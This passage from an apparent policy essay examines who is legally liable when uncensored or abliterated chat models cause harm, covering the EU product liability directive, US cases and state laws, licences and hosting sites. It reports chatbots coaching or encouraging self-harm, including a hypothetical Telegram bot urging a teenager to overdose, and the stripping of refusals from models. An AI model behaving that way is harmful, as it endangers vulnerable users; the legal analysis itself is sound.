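The AI Act's fines go to public authorities, so an injured person needs a separate claim for compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU Monitor gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law, and it will apply to products marketed after that date. The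 existing Dolphin models came out earlier, under rules from 1985 that left it unclear what counts as a product.

The Directive's preamble comes close to Hartford's division of responsibility. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting such software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. A company that builds the software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not. Suppose a hobbyist gives away an uncensored model and a firm builds a paid homework helper on it. If the model coaches a pupil in self-harm, the pupil's family could claim against the firm but not the hobbyist.

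The exemption is less certain for more commercial makers. Something supplied free can still be part of a commercial activity, and Venice has paid the Dolphin team to make models that anyone can download. The exemption may also not cover models built on Llama, because Meta's licence restricts their use and the exemption is for software that anyone may freely use and change. Abliteration clearly falls outside the exemption because it charges for access to its model. When the exemption doesn't apply, an injured person could sue both the company that sold the finished product and the company that sold it a defective model.

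A seller who falls under the Directive can't rely on a warning like the one on Hartford's card, because the preamble rules out using a warning to make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts will ask what safety the public at large is entitled to expect and consider foreseeable misuse, including the way children behave. They will also consider the product's intended purpose and users, so a model without refusals is not necessarily defective. For example, a tool sold only to professional security testers can reasonably answer questions that a homework helper should not.

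The Directive also treats a substantially modified product as new, and whoever modified it as its manufacturer. Where product safety law has no more specific test, a change in the product's "risk profile" is enough. Removing a model's refusals probably qualifies, so a company that sold an uncensored Llama could be its manufacturer under the Directive without being its provider under the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg want to end such mismatches by having both laws use the same test for a substantial modification.

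They also suggest keeping the original model, so that investigators can check whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the modification. This would work especially well for an uncensored version of an instruct model. If Meta's Llama refuses the same request every time, Meta has a good defence and the fine-tuner does not. Investigators would learn much less from the comparison if the fine-tune was made directly from a pretrained model, because there were no refusals to remove.

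Many victims would get nothing from the Directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email would have to rely on another law. A defendant could also argue, as in the mushroom encyclopedia case, that the harm came from information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. European courts have yet to decide how that exclusion applies to a chatbot's advice.

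### American courts and state laws

An American court began to address the same problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the companion service Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

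The judge also let claims proceed against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped integrate it. American law usually doesn't hold a supplier liable if its component is sound and it has no part in designing the final product. This rule would help a developer who posts a model online and never learns who uses it, but would help the Dolphin team less with the models they made for Venice.

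State laws on companion chatbots put the duty on the operator, which fits composable alignment. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services, and lets injured users sue. New York has required operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help since November 2025. An operator could meet these duties by adding a filter to an uncensored model or by choosing a model that already responds well. These laws make Hartford's advice to add a layer before offering a service a legal requirement for companion chatbots, but only to address suicide and self-harm.

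Another California law, AB 316, supports Hartford's view that the user can't blame the model, and applies the same rule to fine-tuners like him. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law removes only this defence, so a plaintiff still has to show that the fine-tuner owed her a duty and that his work caused her injury.

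### Licences and hosting sites

A model's original developer can set conditions that also apply to versions that others build from it. OpenRouter's listing for a Dolphin model built on Llama 3 describes the model as free of alignment, then makes its use subject to Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids uses such as violence, fraud and weapons development. Users are therefore still bound by Meta's rules, even though Hartford has removed Meta's values from the weights. From Llama 3.2 onwards, the policy also forbids removing Meta's safety measures, which seems to rule out uncensored fine-tunes altogether.

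Still, licences are weak protection. Meta has to notice a breach and think it worth pursuing, and someone harmed by the model usually can't enforce a contract between Meta and someone else. Fine-tuners can also choose a model with looser terms. Mistral released the 24-billion-parameter model behind Dolphin's Venice edition under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the model.

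Hosting sites could do more, because most of these models reach the public through a few of them. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits various kinds of illegal and abusive material, including sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. It has no general rule that a chat model must refuse anything, and the thousands of uncensored models on the site suggest that Hugging Face doesn't treat missing refusals as a violation. In 2022 it did block downloads of one text model, GPT-4chan, whose maker had trained it on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and then used it to post there. Uncensored models that will write the same things on request stay up, presumably because Hugging Face regards them as general tools.

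The distinction is reasonable, but moderation has been poor even where the policy is clear. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on the site. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3% of the tools in the report had any moderation. These results don't measure how Hugging Face handles chat models, but they are a bad sign for anyone who expects the host to add the safeguards that makers and deployers leave out.

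The new EU liability rules put little added pressure on platforms. A platform that only connects traders with consumers keeps its existing protection, but it can become liable if it makes a product look like its own and then fails to promptly identify a responsible business in the EU.

### When there is nobody to sue

Suppose a 16-year-old in France talks every night to a free Telegram bot that runs a repackaged Dolphin model with no filter. One night it encourages her to take an overdose, which she survives. The hobbyist who made the model gave it away with a warning. He may well be exempt from the new Directive, and he probably isn't a provider under the AI Act. The bot's operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, both under Hartford's principle and in law, but she knows him only by a username. If the operator runs the bot as a hobby, the Directive may not cover him either.

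Her family might still have a claim under France's ordinary negligence law, which the Directive does not change. They would first have to find the operator, probably with help from Telegram and the police, and he may have no money. Hartford's rule would not help them, because "you" on the card could mean the operator, whom they can't find, or the person typing, which would make the girl herself responsible.

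The rule is easier to defend when an adult installs the model on his own laptop, since he chose it and could read the warning. But a man who was well when he installed it may be suicidal a year later, and his children may use the same computer. In such cases there is no separate deployer to share the blame.

Under the Directive's preamble, member states may, but don't have to, use publicly or privately funded schemes to compensate victims when nobody is liable or the liable company no longer exists.
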